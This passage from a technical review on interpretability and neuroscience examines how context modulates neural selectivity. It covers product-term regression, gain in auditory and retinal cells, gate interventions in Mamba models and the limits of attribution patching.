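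*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) takes a simpler approach, training an ordinary autoencoder on the mean activity over a span of tokens. Averaging largely cancels the details of individual words and leaves broad topics. But if a feature's meaning reversed halfway through the span, the average would hide the change.

### Steady activity and steady meaning

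There is good evidence that many features last. Luo and colleagues found that even in standard autoencoders, which have no built-in memory, the model's activity stayed aligned with a feature's direction after the feature had fired. This alignment faded more slowly in natural documents than in sequences of sentences from unrelated documents, so the alignment partly reflects a continuing topic. When Bhalla and colleagues joined several unrelated texts, their features were fairly steady within each text and mostly switched at the boundaries.

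However, a feature can stay active without keeping its meaning. Some features in the joined texts remained active after the topic changed. A label such as "biology" would then describe the earlier text rather than the current words. The explanation scores don't settle whether a feature keeps its meaning, because they average over a sample of passages.

The factuality direction is stronger evidence of stable meaning, because the researchers compared it with known answers in more than one context. After the chakras conversation, it still separated true from false answers to general questions, but it had reversed on the topic under discussion. The researchers would have missed that reversal if they had checked only general questions. Stability on general questions also depends on the method used to find the direction. The factuality direction was found using labelled answers. When Lampinen and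 colleagues used a technique that finds a truth direction without them, its accuracy after long conversations often fell below chance even on general questions.

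## Does measuring selectivity separately in each context reveal the modulation?

Lampinen and colleagues found the reversal in Gemma by asking the same questions after different conversations. In the general procedure, called conditioning on context, a researcher estimates the response to the same inputs in each context, without changing the network, and compares the results. This can reveal modulation that an average across contexts hides, provided the researcher picks the right contexts and has enough data in each. Neuroscientists have used this method longest, so most of the evidence here comes from recorded neurons.

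### A regression with a product term

Suppose a unit responds to an input x with a slope of 0.9 in one context and 0.1 in another. If we code the contexts as c = +1 and c = −1, a single regression covers both:

y = b₀ + b₁x + b₂c + b₃cx.

The slope in context c is b₁ + b₃c, where b₁ = 0.5 is the average slope and b₃ = 0.4 is half the difference between the slopes. The coefficient b₂ measures any shift of the whole curve. If b₀ and b₂ are both zero, y = 0.5x + 0.4cx.

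A model without the product term gives a slope of 0.5, which the unit never has. But if x has mean 0 and variance 1 and the contexts are equally common, the model still explains 61 per cent of the variance (0.25 out of 0.41), and a researcher could easily attribute the rest to noise.

The coefficient of x also depends on how we code the contexts. If we use 0 and 1 instead of −1 and +1, the same data give y = 0.1x + 0.8cx, and the coefficient of x is now the slope in the context coded 0. Leaving out the b₂c term is worse, because a shift can then look like modulation. For example, a response of 0.5x + c has a slope of 0.5 in both contexts. But if x is equally often 1 or 3, a regression on x and cx alone gives cx a coefficient of 0.4, the same as for the unit whose slope really changes.

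To test whether the slopes differ, a researcher can shuffle the context labels many times and count how often the shuffled data give a difference as large as the real one. Detecting a difference between slopes takes about four times as many trials as detecting a single slope of the same size, because each context supplies only half of the trials and the errors in both slopes affect the difference.

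### How neighbouring sounds set the gain

Williamson, Ahrens and colleagues applied this procedure to hearing in *Input-Specific Gain Modulation by Local Sensory Context Shapes Cortical and Thalamic Responses* (2016). They played random chords to anaesthetised mice and analysed 64 recordings from the auditory cortex and 101 from the thalamus, which relays sound information to the cortex. Such neurons are usually described by a receptive field, which has one fixed weight for each combination of frequency and delay and predicts the response as the weighted sum of the recent sound.

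In one example recording, they measured how steeply the response rose with the sound level at two positions in the receptive field, about an octave apart. They measured each slope separately for moments when the sound energy around that position was in the lowest, middle or highest third of its range. At the first position, the slope was almost zero in the lowest third and well above average in the highest (p = 0.003). The second position showed the same trend (p = 0.041). But the slope at one position did not change significantly with the sound around the other (p = 0.81 and 0.21). A single gain for the whole neuron would have changed both slopes together, so the gain must apply to individual inputs.

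That demonstration covers one recording, and its measure of context came from a model the researchers had fitted to the data. The model itself provides the evidence for the whole set of recordings:

r(t) = r₀ + Σ_{j,k} w_{jk} s(t−j, k) · [1 + Σ_{m,n} v_{mn} s(t−j−m, k+n)].

Here s is the sound energy at a given time and frequency, and w is the ordinary receptive field. The term in square brackets is the gain on each input. The weights v set how this gain depends on the sounds just before the input and at nearby frequencies. Multiplying out the bracket gives a regression with product terms, where both the input and its context are sounds.

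A model with a free coefficient for every pair of sounds would need nearly 52,000 parameters. Williamson and colleagues used 1,046 by applying the same context weights around every input. They checked this assumption by allowing different context weights in two parts of the receptive field, for example the parts that excite the neuron and the parts that inhibit it. The two sets of weights were similar, and allowing them to differ did not improve predictions.

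The table gives the share of the sound-driven response that each model explained, after extrapolating to recordings without noise. The quadratic models also contain products of sounds but constrain them differently.

| Model | Cortex, new data | Cortex, data used for fitting | Thalamus, new data | Thalamus, data used for fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed receptive field | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
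| Context-dependent gain | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Quadratic, one dimension | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Quadratic, two dimensions | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.99 |

Williamson and colleagues report that context-dependent gain improved predictions by 41 per cent in cortex and 16 per cent in thalamus. Those figures use the midpoint between each model's score on the data used to fit it and its score on new data. On new data alone, the improvements are about 19 and 8 per cent. The scores on new data matter because a close fit doesn't ensure better predictions. The two-dimensional quadratic model, for example, fitted the cortical recordings almost perfectly but predicted new ones little better than the fixed receptive field did.

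In cortex, the median gain was 0.73, so a sound typically had about three-quarters of the effect it would have had on its own. Earlier sounds at a similar frequency lowered the gain, while nearly simultaneous sounds at other frequencies raised it. Lower gain can make a neuron fire more, because it also weakens the effect of sounds that inhibit the neuron.

### Cells that prefer light in one image and dark in another

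A gain that stays positive can't reverse the effect of a stimulus, but in some retinal cells that effect does reverse. Neuroscientists call retinal ganglion cells ON cells if they fire when their part of the scene gets brighter and OFF cells if they fire when it gets darker. Goldin, Lefebvre and colleagues (2022), in *Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina*, tested whether these labels hold for natural images. They flashed photographs at isolated retinas from mice and axolotls (a kind of salamander), each time adding a different faint checkerboard pattern. For each cell and photograph, they averaged the patterns, weighting each by the number of spikes it evoked. The weighted average shows which small changes to that photograph make the cell fire more, so it estimates the gradient at that image.

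They found that 14 per cent of the mouse cells and 16.7 per cent of the axolotl cells were ON for some photographs and OFF for others. The photographs had the same average brightness and contrast, and the researchers mixed them in random order, so adaptation to one kind of image can't explain the result. Because they tested only seven or eight photographs per mouse retina and four per axolotl retina, they may have missed other cells that switch. A convolutional network fitted to some of the cells predicted that 54 per cent of those from mice and 66 per cent of those from axolotls would switch for at least some of 2,910 photographs.

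The standard model of a ganglion cell applies a fixed set of weights to the image and passes the sum through a rising curve. Like the single tanh unit, it can't produce a switch, because a rising curve can't reverse the sign of a weight.

However, two pathways that block negative values are enough. Let b be the brightness of one spot in the photograph relative to grey, either +1 or −1, and let x be a small change added to it. An ON pathway outputs max(0, b + x), an OFF pathway outputs max(0, −b − x), and the ganglion cell adds the two outputs. Its response is 1 + x on a bright spot and 1 − x on a dark one.

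The fitted network used a similar combination of pathways. Goldin and colleagues tested the idea with a drug that blocks the ON pathway in the mouse retina. Among cells that had switched, only 4 per cent of the ON preferences were still detectable afterward, compared with 26 per cent of the OFF preferences. The OFF figure is also low because cells lose sensitivity during hours of recording, so the evidence is the difference between the two figures (p = 0.002).

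Whether the photograph modulates these cells depends on what we count as the input. If we count the added pattern as the input and the photograph as the context, the two interact. But the response in the example depends only on b + x, the total brightness of the spot. If we count that total as the input, the cell has a fixed V-shaped response curve, and the photograph only determines which side of the V the cell is on.

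Goldin and colleagues propose a similar description, in which the cells respond to local contrast. They measure contrast as the squared difference from grey at each point, averaged over the centre of the receptive field. This is a sum of separate terms for each point, so the points don't interact, although the slope at every point changes sign at grey. Under this description, the label "responds to contrast" holds for every photograph. Local contrast explained 48 per cent of the variance in the mouse cells' responses, compared with 58 per cent for the convolutional network. The researchers call the network only slightly better, but for the axolotl cells the figures were 46 and 74 per cent, so contrast misses much of what the network captures there.

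Geffen, de Vries and Meister (2007), in *Retinal Ganglion Cells Can Rapidly Change Polarity from Off to On*, found that many salamander ganglion cells switched from OFF to ON for about 100 milliseconds after a shift in the image far outside their receptive fields. The shift changed the strength of the cells' ON and OFF inputs in opposite directions, as the gate did in the earlier pair of LSTM cells. This context is separate from the brightness in the receptive field, so the switch is modulation however we label that brightness.

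### A colour preference that shifts with behaviour

Context can also be the animal's state. When a mouse starts to run, neurons in its visual cortex respond more strongly, but they keep their preferred orientation, according to the review *Action and learning shape the activity of neuronal circuits* (2018). A label such as "prefers vertical edges" therefore holds in both states, even though the size of the response changes.

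Colour preference was less stable. Franke, Willeke and colleagues (2022), in *State-dependent pupil dilation rapidly shifts visual feature selectivity*, showed awake mice natural scenes in green and ultraviolet light, both of which mice can see. They trained a network to predict each neuron's activity from the image and the mouse's running speed and pupil size. They then set the behavioural inputs to a quiet state (no running and a small pupil) or an active one (running and a large pupil), and searched for the image that most excited each model neuron in that state.

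In the quiet state, nearly all the neurons preferred images with more green. In the active state, preferences shifted toward ultraviolet, while the spatial pattern of the preferred images stayed largely the same. In four of the six mice, the shift was already present one second after the change of state.

Conditioning a fitted model on state lets researchers compare responses to the same image in both states, even if no mouse saw it in both. But the comparison depends on the model's accuracy, so Franke and colleagues also sorted real responses to simple coloured stimuli by pupil size. The shift also appeared in these responses, although in the front part of the visual cortex it appeared only when they compared more extreme pupil sizes.

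They then used eye drops to separate the effects of pupil size from those of the rest of the active state. Widening the pupil shifted preferences toward ultraviolet even when the mouse was quiet. With the pupil constricted, running still strengthened the responses but no longer produced a significant shift toward ultraviolet. A wider pupil lets in up to ten times as much light, which shifts vision from the green-sensitive rods toward the cones, some of which are sensitive to ultraviolet. When they kept the pupil wide and dimmed the screen about thirtyfold, preferences moved back toward green.

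The cortical neurons' colour tuning changed with behaviour, and measuring it separately in each behavioural context correctly detected the change. But the cause was in the eye, several stages before the recorded neurons.

### Reading the slope at every moment

Sorting moments into a few contexts assumes that selectivity is the same within each context. Keshishian, Akbari and colleagues (2020) avoided this assumption in *Estimating and interpreting nonlinear receptive field of sensory neural responses* by estimating a new receptive field at every moment. They recorded from 97 sites in the auditory cortex of five neurosurgical patients as they listened to stories. For each site, they trained a convolutional network to predict the activity from the preceding 400 milliseconds of sound, then took the derivative of the network's output with respect to that sound.

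Their networks were built from ReLUs, so the calculation is exact. For any given sound, each ReLU is either off or passing its input on unchanged. Removing the units that are off and multiplying the remaining weights gives the linear weights that the network applies at that moment.

The retinal example is a small network of this kind, since each of its pathways is a ReLU. A bright spot activates only the ON unit, giving a slope of +1, while a dark spot activates only the OFF unit, giving a slope of −1. Averaging the two slopes would hide the reversal, as in the sign-flip example.

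The derivative is the plain gradient, one of the simplest attribution methods. It captures modulation because Keshishian and colleagues calculated it at each state and compared the results before averaging. When they averaged it over all moments, they got something close to the ordinary fixed receptive field, although the match was worse for sites with more complex responses.

The receptive field changed in three main ways. It could become stronger or weaker, its pattern could change, or it could keep its pattern while its delay grew from one moment to the next, so that the site kept responding to the same brief sound as time passed. Keshishian and colleagues call this last change "temporal hold" and compare it to a short-term memory. Both temporal hold and changes of pattern were more common beyond the primary auditory cortex. The networks also outperformed the linear model by more there,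 raising the explained variance by 0.13 on average, compared with 0.07 in the region that contains the primary cortex.

After correcting for changes in delay, the researchers grouped the receptive fields by shape and found only one main group at 84.9 per cent of sites. The grouping ignored differences in strength, so the gain at a site with one group could still vary widely.

These receptive fields were calculated from the fitted networks, not measured directly in the brain, whereas Goldin and colleagues measured theirs directly in the retina. To check that the fields were stable, the researchers trained 20 networks per site, each without a different twentieth of the data, and kept only weights whose sign agreed in at least 19 networks. The derivative doesn't identify which part of the sound changed the slope. To find out, a researcher would need to compare sounds that differ only in the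 suspected context, or calculate how the derivative changes with each input.

Keshishian and colleagues say their method can't be used for networks with recurrent connections, where the relevant past has no fixed length. The input Jacobian that revealed the effect of "not" applies the same idea to one step of a recurrent network, using the hidden state in place of the past inputs. In Keshishian and colleagues' data, recurrent networks predicted the responses only about 1 to 3 per cent better, so the 400-millisecond window probably left out little of the relevant past.

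### Finding contexts that nobody has labelled

All of this assumes that someone knows which contexts to compare. A switching linear dynamical system estimates the contexts and the effects of inputs together. It describes a state h that follows one of several linear rules, with a hidden label z that says which rule applies at each step:

h_t = A_z h_{t−1} + V_z u_t + b_z + noise.

The matrix V_z gives the immediate effect of the input u under rule z. If the rules differ only in b_z, the context shifts the state without modulating the input. A difference in V_z changes the input's immediate effect, and a difference in A_z changes how that effect evolves afterward. A researcher has to choose the number of rules, and adding more improves the fit but makes the result harder to interpret.

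Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, adapted this idea to recurrent networks. Earlier analyses approximated a network by linear rules around its fixed points, but it was often unclear which fixed point to use at a given moment. Smith and colleagues trained a second network, E, to choose the point from the current state. With J_rec and J_inp as the recurrent and input Jacobians at that point, their model is

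e_t = E(a_{t−1}), a_t − e_t = J_rec(a_{t−1} − e_t) + J_inp(u_t − u*),

where a_t is the model's state, e_t the chosen point and u* a typical input. They trained this model and the recurrent network together, with penalties if e_t was not close to a fixed point or if a_t drifted away from the network's own state. The number of rules doesn't have to be set in advance, because E can choose any point.

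The model could follow the recurrent network through whole sequences, whereas the standard method accumulated so much error that the researchers used it only to predict one step at a time. But training the model and the recurrent network together can change the network being studied. On a task of remembering three on/off signals, the recurrent network developed a different arrangement of fixed points from one trained alone. This happened even when it started from the weights of a network that had already learned the task, so the explanation may not apply to the original network.

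On a version of the motion-and-colour task, joint training changed the solution little, and the model recovered selection vectors like those Mante and colleagues had described. But the researchers set u* to the cue that indicates which evidence is relevant, so this didn't test whether the method can find unlabelled contexts. Their third test used recordings of 202 neurons from a monkey making reaching movements under 108 conditions. The model learned the same linear rule for all conditions, so the method doesn't find switches merely because it allows them.

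The sentiment networks might be a harder case. "Not" pushes the state away from the line of fixed points for only a few words, and a rule taken from the nearest fixed point could miss how the Jacobian changes away from that line. Smith and colleagues expect their approximation to fail where linear rules around fixed points describe a network poorly, but they didn't test the approximation on language.

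In brain recordings, researchers can identify states using a different signal from the one they want to explain. Akella, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering neuronal variability across states reveals dynamic sensory encoding*, identified states in the mouse visual cortex using local field potentials, which are slow voltage changes produced by many cells together. They fitted a hidden Markov model, which assumes a sequence of unseen states, to these potentials, then modelled individual neurons' responses separately in each state. Using a different signal to identify the states reduces the risk of circularity. If researchers sorted moments by how strongly a neuron responded and then compared its responses across the groups, the groups would differ even if the neuron had no states.

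Selectivity may also change gradually instead of switching between contexts. *Temporal variability of spectro-temporal receptive fields in the anesthetized auditory cortex* (2014) describes a way to estimate receptive fields whose parameters vary over time, without dividing the recording into contexts.

### Where conditioning fails

The number of contexts grows quickly with the number of context variables: ten yes-or-no variables make 1,024 contexts, so an experiment with 10,000 trials would have only about ten per context. A regression with one product term per variable needs just 22 coefficients, but it assumes that each variable changes the slope independently of the others.

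Measuring selectivity separately in each context can miss the modulation completely if the contexts are defined by only some of the variables that affect the slope. Suppose the slope of the response to x is c₁c₂, where each context variable is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. If we condition only on c₁, the slope averages zero both when c₁ is +1 and when it is −1, just as it does without conditioning. We would conclude that x has no effect in either context, although its slope is always +1 or −1.

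The inputs may also differ between contexts. Suppose a unit computes tanh(x), which does not depend on context. If x lies between 0 and 1 in one context and between 2 and 3 in the other, the unit's average slope is 0.76 in the first and 0.03 in the second. The slopes differ only because the inputs fall on different parts of the same curve. Presenting the same inputs in both contexts solves the problem in a laboratory, but in ordinary text or natural scenes some inputs may hardly ever occur in one of the contexts.

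The same image on a screen may not give the eye the same input, as the experiments on pupil size showed. *The central histaminergic system slows visual processing in the retina* (2025) considers whether this explains the effect on vision of histamine, a chemical involved in wakefulness. It estimates cells' responses separately for wide and narrow pupils and concludes that changes in pupil size did not cause the effect.

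The effect of an unrecorded state looks like noise. Sooriyaarachchi, Zhan and Baker (2025) note in *Cortical state contributions to neuronal response variability in the early visual cortex* that neurons respond inconsistently to repeated presentations of the same image, and that researchers often average this variation away. They argue that much of it may come from changes in cortical state, which they measured in cats by recording the activity of the surrounding population of neurons.

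An unrecorded state can change how much responses vary. For the unit with slopes of 0.9 and 0.1, the variance caused by the hidden context is 0.16x², so responses to large inputs vary more than responses to small ones. This pattern only suggests a hidden state, because the noise in neurons' firing usually also increases with the strength of the response.

Finally, a changed response doesn't show where the change happened. Suppose an upstream unit computes u = cx and the recorded unit copies it, so v = u. The slope of v with respect to x reverses with the context even though nothing gates v itself. If we can also record u, we can measure the slope of v with respect to u, which is 1 in both contexts.

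The source of modulation is harder to locate in brain circuits with feedback. Neurons in the visual thalamus respond much more strongly to rapid flicker when a mouse is alert than when it is quiet. Recordings alone don't show where this difference arises, because the thalamus both sends visual information to the cortex and receives feedback from it. Reinhold, Resulaj and Scanziani (2023), in *Brain State-Dependent Modulation of Thalamic Visual Processing by Cortico-Thalamic Feedback*, silenced the feedback to find out how much it contributed.

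Soldado-Magraner and colleagues could fit the prefrontal responses equally well with changing dynamics or changing inputs. In the model with changing inputs, attention had to alter signals in sensory areas slightly, while in the model with changing dynamics, the prefrontal circuit had to amplify its inputs briefly.

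## Does intervening on gates and states reveal the modulation?

Recordings alone left two explanations of the monkeys' prefrontal responses equally plausible. In an artificial network, a researcher can set a gate or state to a chosen value, leave everything else alone, and see whether an input's effect changes. This is the most direct test of modulation, although an intervention can create an effect that doesn't occur in the network's normal operation, or hide one that does.

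### The two-by-two test

We need four runs to find out whether the gate changes the effect of the signal in the earlier product, y = gs. The gate is either open (0.9) or nearly closed (0.1), and the signal is either present (2) or absent (0). The table compares the product with a function that only adds its inputs, y = 2g + s.

| Function | Signal | Gate at 0.9 | Gate at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product, gs | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
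| Product, gs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Product, gs | Effect of the signal | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Sum, 2g + s | 2 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Sum, 2g + s | 0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Sum, 2g + s | Effect of the signal | 2 | 2 |

The difference between the signal's two effects is 1.6 for the product and 0 for the sum. A single intervention can't distinguish the functions, because closing the gate while the signal is present lowers both outputs by 1.6.

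This is the four-point difference from earlier, except that the researcher now sets both factors instead of waiting for them to vary. The result can still depend on which output quantity the researcher measures.

### Four kinds of intervention

| Intervention | What the researcher changes | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Clamping a gate | The value of one gate | Does this gate control how much of the signal gets through? |
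| Replacing a state | The hidden state, using one from another context | Is the difference between the states enough to change the response? |
| Freezing gates, then freeing them | Whether the gates respond to a new input | How much of the input's effect passes through the gates? |
| Editing a query or key | The attention scores, but not the vectors they weight | Does context change where a head attends, and from which side? |

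Arras and colleagues concluded that in the moneybag LSTM, a stored memory of the moneybag opened the input gate of a coin counter. We could test this by clamping that gate, holding it open when a coin arrives in an episode without the moneybag and shut in an episode with one. If the gate carries the moneybag's effect, the coin should count in the first episode but not in the second. If shutting the gate stops the coin from counting but opening it doesn't make the coin count, then counting the coin requires something besides an open gate.

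In an ordinary LSTM, clamping a gate also changes the cell's output, which helps set every later gate. Letting the later gates respond gives the clamp's total effect, while holding them at their recorded values isolates the effect of the clamped gate.

For the comparison of frozen and free gates, let f(x, g) be the output for input x and gate values g, and let g(x) be the gate values that x normally produces. We change the input from x to x′ twice, once with the gates frozen at their old values and once with the gates free. The gap is

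f(x′, g(x′)) − f(x′, g(x)).

Consider again the word with a value of 0 that set the gate to 0.9 and erased most of a stored 2. Suppose it replaces a neutral word whose value and gate are both 0. The state stays at 2 if the gate is frozen and falls to 0.2 if the gate is free. The gap of −1.8 is the word's whole effect, which the decomposition with frozen gates scored as zero. To show that the word modulates the stored value, we also need the gap when nothing is stored. That gap is 0 here, whereas a gate that simply added something to the output would produce a gap in both cases.

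In an attention layer, a researcher can edit the activity at one position just for a head's score calculation, leaving its other uses unchanged. Editing the query side tests whether context changes the query at the reading position, and editing the key side tests whether it changes the key at the source position. The steering experiments on "banana" and "Aunt Sally" used these two kinds of edits.

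### Swapping the gates in a language model

Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, came close to clamping gates in a large recurrent language model. They gave two Mamba-2 models, with about 7 and 8 billion parameters, a synthetic phonebook and asked for one person's number. The prompt named the person before the phonebook began, so the model only had to recognize the right entry rather than store every one. Accuracy still fell as the phonebooks got longer. Putting the word "target" in front of the right entry greatly improved accuracy, more than doubling it for the larger model on long phonebooks.

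The researchers suspected that the extra word worked through Δ, the step size that acts as a gate in Mamba. They ran 500 phonebooks with the word (marked) and without it (unmarked), and recorded Δ at the ten digits of the right number in every layer. Then they copied the values from one run into the other. Copying the marked values into the unmarked run raised accuracy nearly to the marked level, and the reverse swap lowered accuracy on the marked phonebook to the unmarked level. Multiplying Δ at the ten digits by a constant above 1 could also bring accuracy on the unmarked version close to perfect, while a constant below 1 could bring it close to zero.

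This experiment varies both the gate and the signal, because the number is random in each phonebook. An answer counts as correct only if all ten digits match. A model that ignored the digits would almost never be right, so accuracy measures how strongly the digits determine the output, and a gate change that alters accuracy alters the effect of the digits. The copied gate values could carry information about the digits, since both versions contain the same number, but this concern doesn't apply when the researchers multiply the existing values by a constant.

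The result does not show how a larger Δ helps. In Mamba, Δ sets both how much of the old state survives, e^{ΔA}, and how strongly the new input enters, ΔB. If A is −1, raising Δ from 0.1 to 1 makes the new input enter ten times as strongly but also cuts the surviving share of the old state from 90 to 37 per cent. The model may do better because it stores the number more strongly or because it erases more of the earlier entries. Changing Δ in only one of the two formulas would distinguish between these explanations.

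Yarden and colleagues also investigated why the gates were too low on the unmarked version. They trained simple classifiers to tell the right entry from the others using the model's activity at each layer. With the extra word, the classifiers did this easily after one or two layers. Without it, their accuracy levelled off only after nearly ten layers, and the gates took several more to reflect the difference. But swapping the gates helped mainly in the early and middle layers, so the information about which entry mattered apparently reached some gates too late. This fits the limitation of input-only gates that Zattra and colleagues pointed out, because earlier layers must first mix the name in the question into the activity at the digits.

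Replacing the whole input to each layer at the ten digits improved accuracy in much the same way as replacing only Δ. The whole input also sets B and C, so this suggests that Δ was responsible for most of the improvement on this task.

### Replacing the state

Replacing a hidden state changes both its stored content and the information that sets the gates, and these changes can cancel out and hide the modulation. In the toy language from the sentiment experiments, suppose the network has just read "not" and the running total is 3. "Bad" now counts as +1, so the total becomes 4. If we instead replace the state before "bad" with one from another text, where the total is 5 and the last word was "the", "bad" counts as −1 and the total is again 4. The replacement seems to have had no effect, although it reversed the effect of "bad".

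Running both states with a neutral word solves the problem. The totals are then 3 and 5, so "bad" adds 1 in one state and subtracts 1 in the other, a two-by-two difference of 2.

In an early intervention with a different aim, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018, *Under the Hood*) trained classifiers to predict from the states of an LSTM language model whether a sentence's verb should be singular or plural. Right after the model processed the subject, the researchers shifted its hidden activations and memory cells slightly to move the classifiers' predictions toward the correct answer. The model then processed the rest of the sentence normally.

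In one example, "An official estimate issued in 2003", the model scored "suggest" slightly higher than the correct "suggests". After the shift it scored "suggests" clearly higher, mainly because the score of the wrong form had dropped. Accuracy on all 41 natural test sentences rose from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent, a gain of only about three sentences. Accuracy on 369 nonsense versions rose from 70.7 to 75.6 per cent, or about 18 sentences.

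The shift also lasted, and the verb's number was easier to read from the gates at later steps, although the researchers had not edited the gates directly. The experiment is good evidence that the model uses the information the classifiers found, but it doesn't show whether that information affected the verb as stored content or by changing the gates. Repeating the edit with the later gates frozen at their original values would help distinguish these possibilities.

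Patching close to the output reveals even less about modulation. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes a test on Mamba-130M, a small language model fine-tuned on two tasks. In one of them, parity, the model had to decide whether the number of ones in a sequence was odd or even. The researchers took the activity near the last layer from a run on the correct sequence and inserted it at the same position in a run on a corrupted sequence. This restored 97.5 per cent of the difference in the model's output, even though the activity at every other position still came from the corrupted sequence.

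Parity is a pure case of modulation, because each new 1 turns odd into even or even into odd. But the researchers intervened with only one layer left to run, so the state they inserted already contained the network's answer. To test the modulation, they would need to insert an "odd" or "even" state earlier in the sequence and then present a 0 or a 1.

In looped transformers such as Hegazy and colleagues' model, researchers can also choose where the replacement state comes from. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) distinguishes states taken from another pass over the same text, from another text, and from another position. Swapping states between passes is most relevant to the gates in Hegazy and colleagues' model, because it changes the state but not the text.

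### Gates frozen and free in an image classifier

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, measured how much a trained network relies on selection, using the smallest model in MambaVision, a family of image classifiers that combine Mamba layers with attention layers. They replaced the selection parameters in all six of the model's Mamba layers with averages over 256 images. One version used a single average, and the other used a separate average for each position in the image, which keeps any fixed pattern across positions and removes only the response to the particular image. The table gives the loss of accuracy on 50,000 images, in percentage points.

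| Frozen parameters | Single average | Average for each position |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| All three | 1.14 | 0.79 |

Disabling all six Mamba layers lowered the score by 3.90 points, so selection's response to the image accounted for about a fifth of their contribution. The share was 32 and 28 per cent in the two larger models. Freezing selection in one layer at a time lowered the score by at most 0.23 points, which alone would have suggested that selection hardly matters.

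A small loss could also mean that freezing is a weak test. To check, Kousar and Zia applied the same procedure to Mamba-130M on a task that needs selection. The model read a sequence of random tokens twice and had to predict the second copy from the first. It normally predicted 19 per cent of the repeated tokens correctly. With either B or C frozen, it predicted none correctly, while its performance on the first copy barely changed. Freezing therefore removed the ability to copy without damaging the model in general.

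In MambaVision, Δ behaved mostly like a fixed schedule across positions, whereas in the phonebook experiment its value could determine whether the model answered correctly. These results are compatible because freezing Δ tests whether a network relies on changes in Δ during normal use, while multiplying Δ by a constant tests how the network would behave if Δ were different. The models and tasks also differed.

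The result also depended on which output was measured. Freezing selection made MambaVision less accurate but raised the average log-probability it gave to the correct class. Kousar and Zia found that the frozen model was more confident even when it was wrong.

### When a gradient stands in for the intervention

Every activation patch requires another run of the network. According to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, a prompt of 1,024 tokens produces 2.7 billion neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects using attribution patching, a method that Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced. If n is an activation in the original run, n′ its value in the other run and L the output measure, the estimate is

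(n′ − n) · ∂L/∂n.

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every activation at once. Nanda calculates that this method would be about 30,000 times faster than patching every attention head at every position in GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt. The estimate was fairly good for small components such as the output of one head, but poor for the residual stream, the running sum that passes from layer to layer.

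The approximation fails where attention is saturated. Suppose a head attends to two positions, and the first position's score is higher by 6. The first position then has a weight of 0.998, and the slope of that weight with respect to the score difference is about 0.0025. If a patched key changes the score difference from +6 to −2, the weight falls to 0.12. The gradient predicts a drop of only 0.02, but the true drop is 0.88.

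Kramár and colleagues correct this by recalculating the attention weights with the patched query or key. They use the gradient only for the rest of the network, so the estimate becomes

(attention weights after the patch − original weights) · ∂L/∂(attention weights).

Applying this correction to all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward runs. In a test on the language model Pythia-12B, it removed many of the cases where attribution patching had ranked an important query or key too low. The same idea should work for an LSTM gate, where recalculating one sigmoid would give the true change in the gate instead of an estimate based on its nearly flat slope.

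A different error arises when an activation has two opposing effects. Suppose its direct effect on the output is 5 and its indirect effect through later layers is −4.8, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 4 per cent, the estimated total is 0.008. Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This requires another backward pass for each layer.

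Neither correction turns attribution patching into a test of modulation. For example, when the product starts at g = 0.1 and s = 0, the gradient predicts that opening the gate to 0.9 will add 0 and that raising the signal to 2 will add 0.2. Doing both adds 1.8, and the 1.6 missing from the prediction is the interaction. Nanda makes the same point about the method in general and recommends it for finding candidates, which researchers should then test with real interventions.

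### Components that compensate

A researcher can patch in either direction. One option is to run the network on the original prompt and insert a component's activity from an altered prompt. The other is to run the altered prompt and insert the activity from the original. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the difference between the two results is

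Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′),

where a is the original prompt, a′ the altered one, M the component and Y the output. This is the two-by-two test again. One factor is the component, and the other is everything else that the change of prompt affects. In the product, if the original values are (0.9, 2) and the altered ones (0.1, 0), patching the gate lowers the output by 1.6 in one direction and raises it by 0 in the other.

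One study examined how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary", and compared these prompts with altered versions in which no name appeared twice. For one attention head, L9H9, inserting its activity from the original prompt into the altered prompt raised the correct name's score relative to the wrong name's by 2.58. Removing the same activity from the original prompt lowered this difference by only 0.29. Researchers who used only one of these interventions could rank the head first or twelfth out of 144, depending on which they chose.

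The obvious explanation, that other heads take over when L9H9 is missing, holds for some heads. Removing L10H2 normally lowered the score by 0.05, but by 0.31 after the researchers had removed the group of heads that copy names. However, three of the four heads that earlier research had described as the closest backups had almost the same effect with or without that group. An interaction therefore shows that the rest of the model changes a component's effect, but not which part is responsible. Another head, L11H2, hurt performance by 0.36 in the intact model but improved it by 0.24 once the name-copying group was gone.

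Because of such effects, removing more heads can lower the score less. Removing the 26 heads thought to perform this task lowered it by 4.75, while removing all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads helped the model when the 26 were present but pushed it toward the wrong name when the 26 were removed.

The size of the interaction also depends on the prompts. If the two prompts are nearly identical, neither the component nor the rest of the model changes much, so their interaction is small and the two patching directions rank the heads almost identically. A small interaction measured on similar prompts is therefore weak evidence that a component acts independently. Benchmarks can be misleading for the same reason. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested 129 small transformers that earlier researchers had compiled from simple programs, and 99 showed essentially no interaction.

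Mamba language models carry information from token to token in the recurrent state and from layer to layer in the residual stream, and the effect of editing one can depend on whether the other is edited too. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) reports that editing both raised the number of successful interventions on Mamba-2 from 114 to 333 out of 335. In Mamba-3, editing the state alone produced the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials, but editing both never did.

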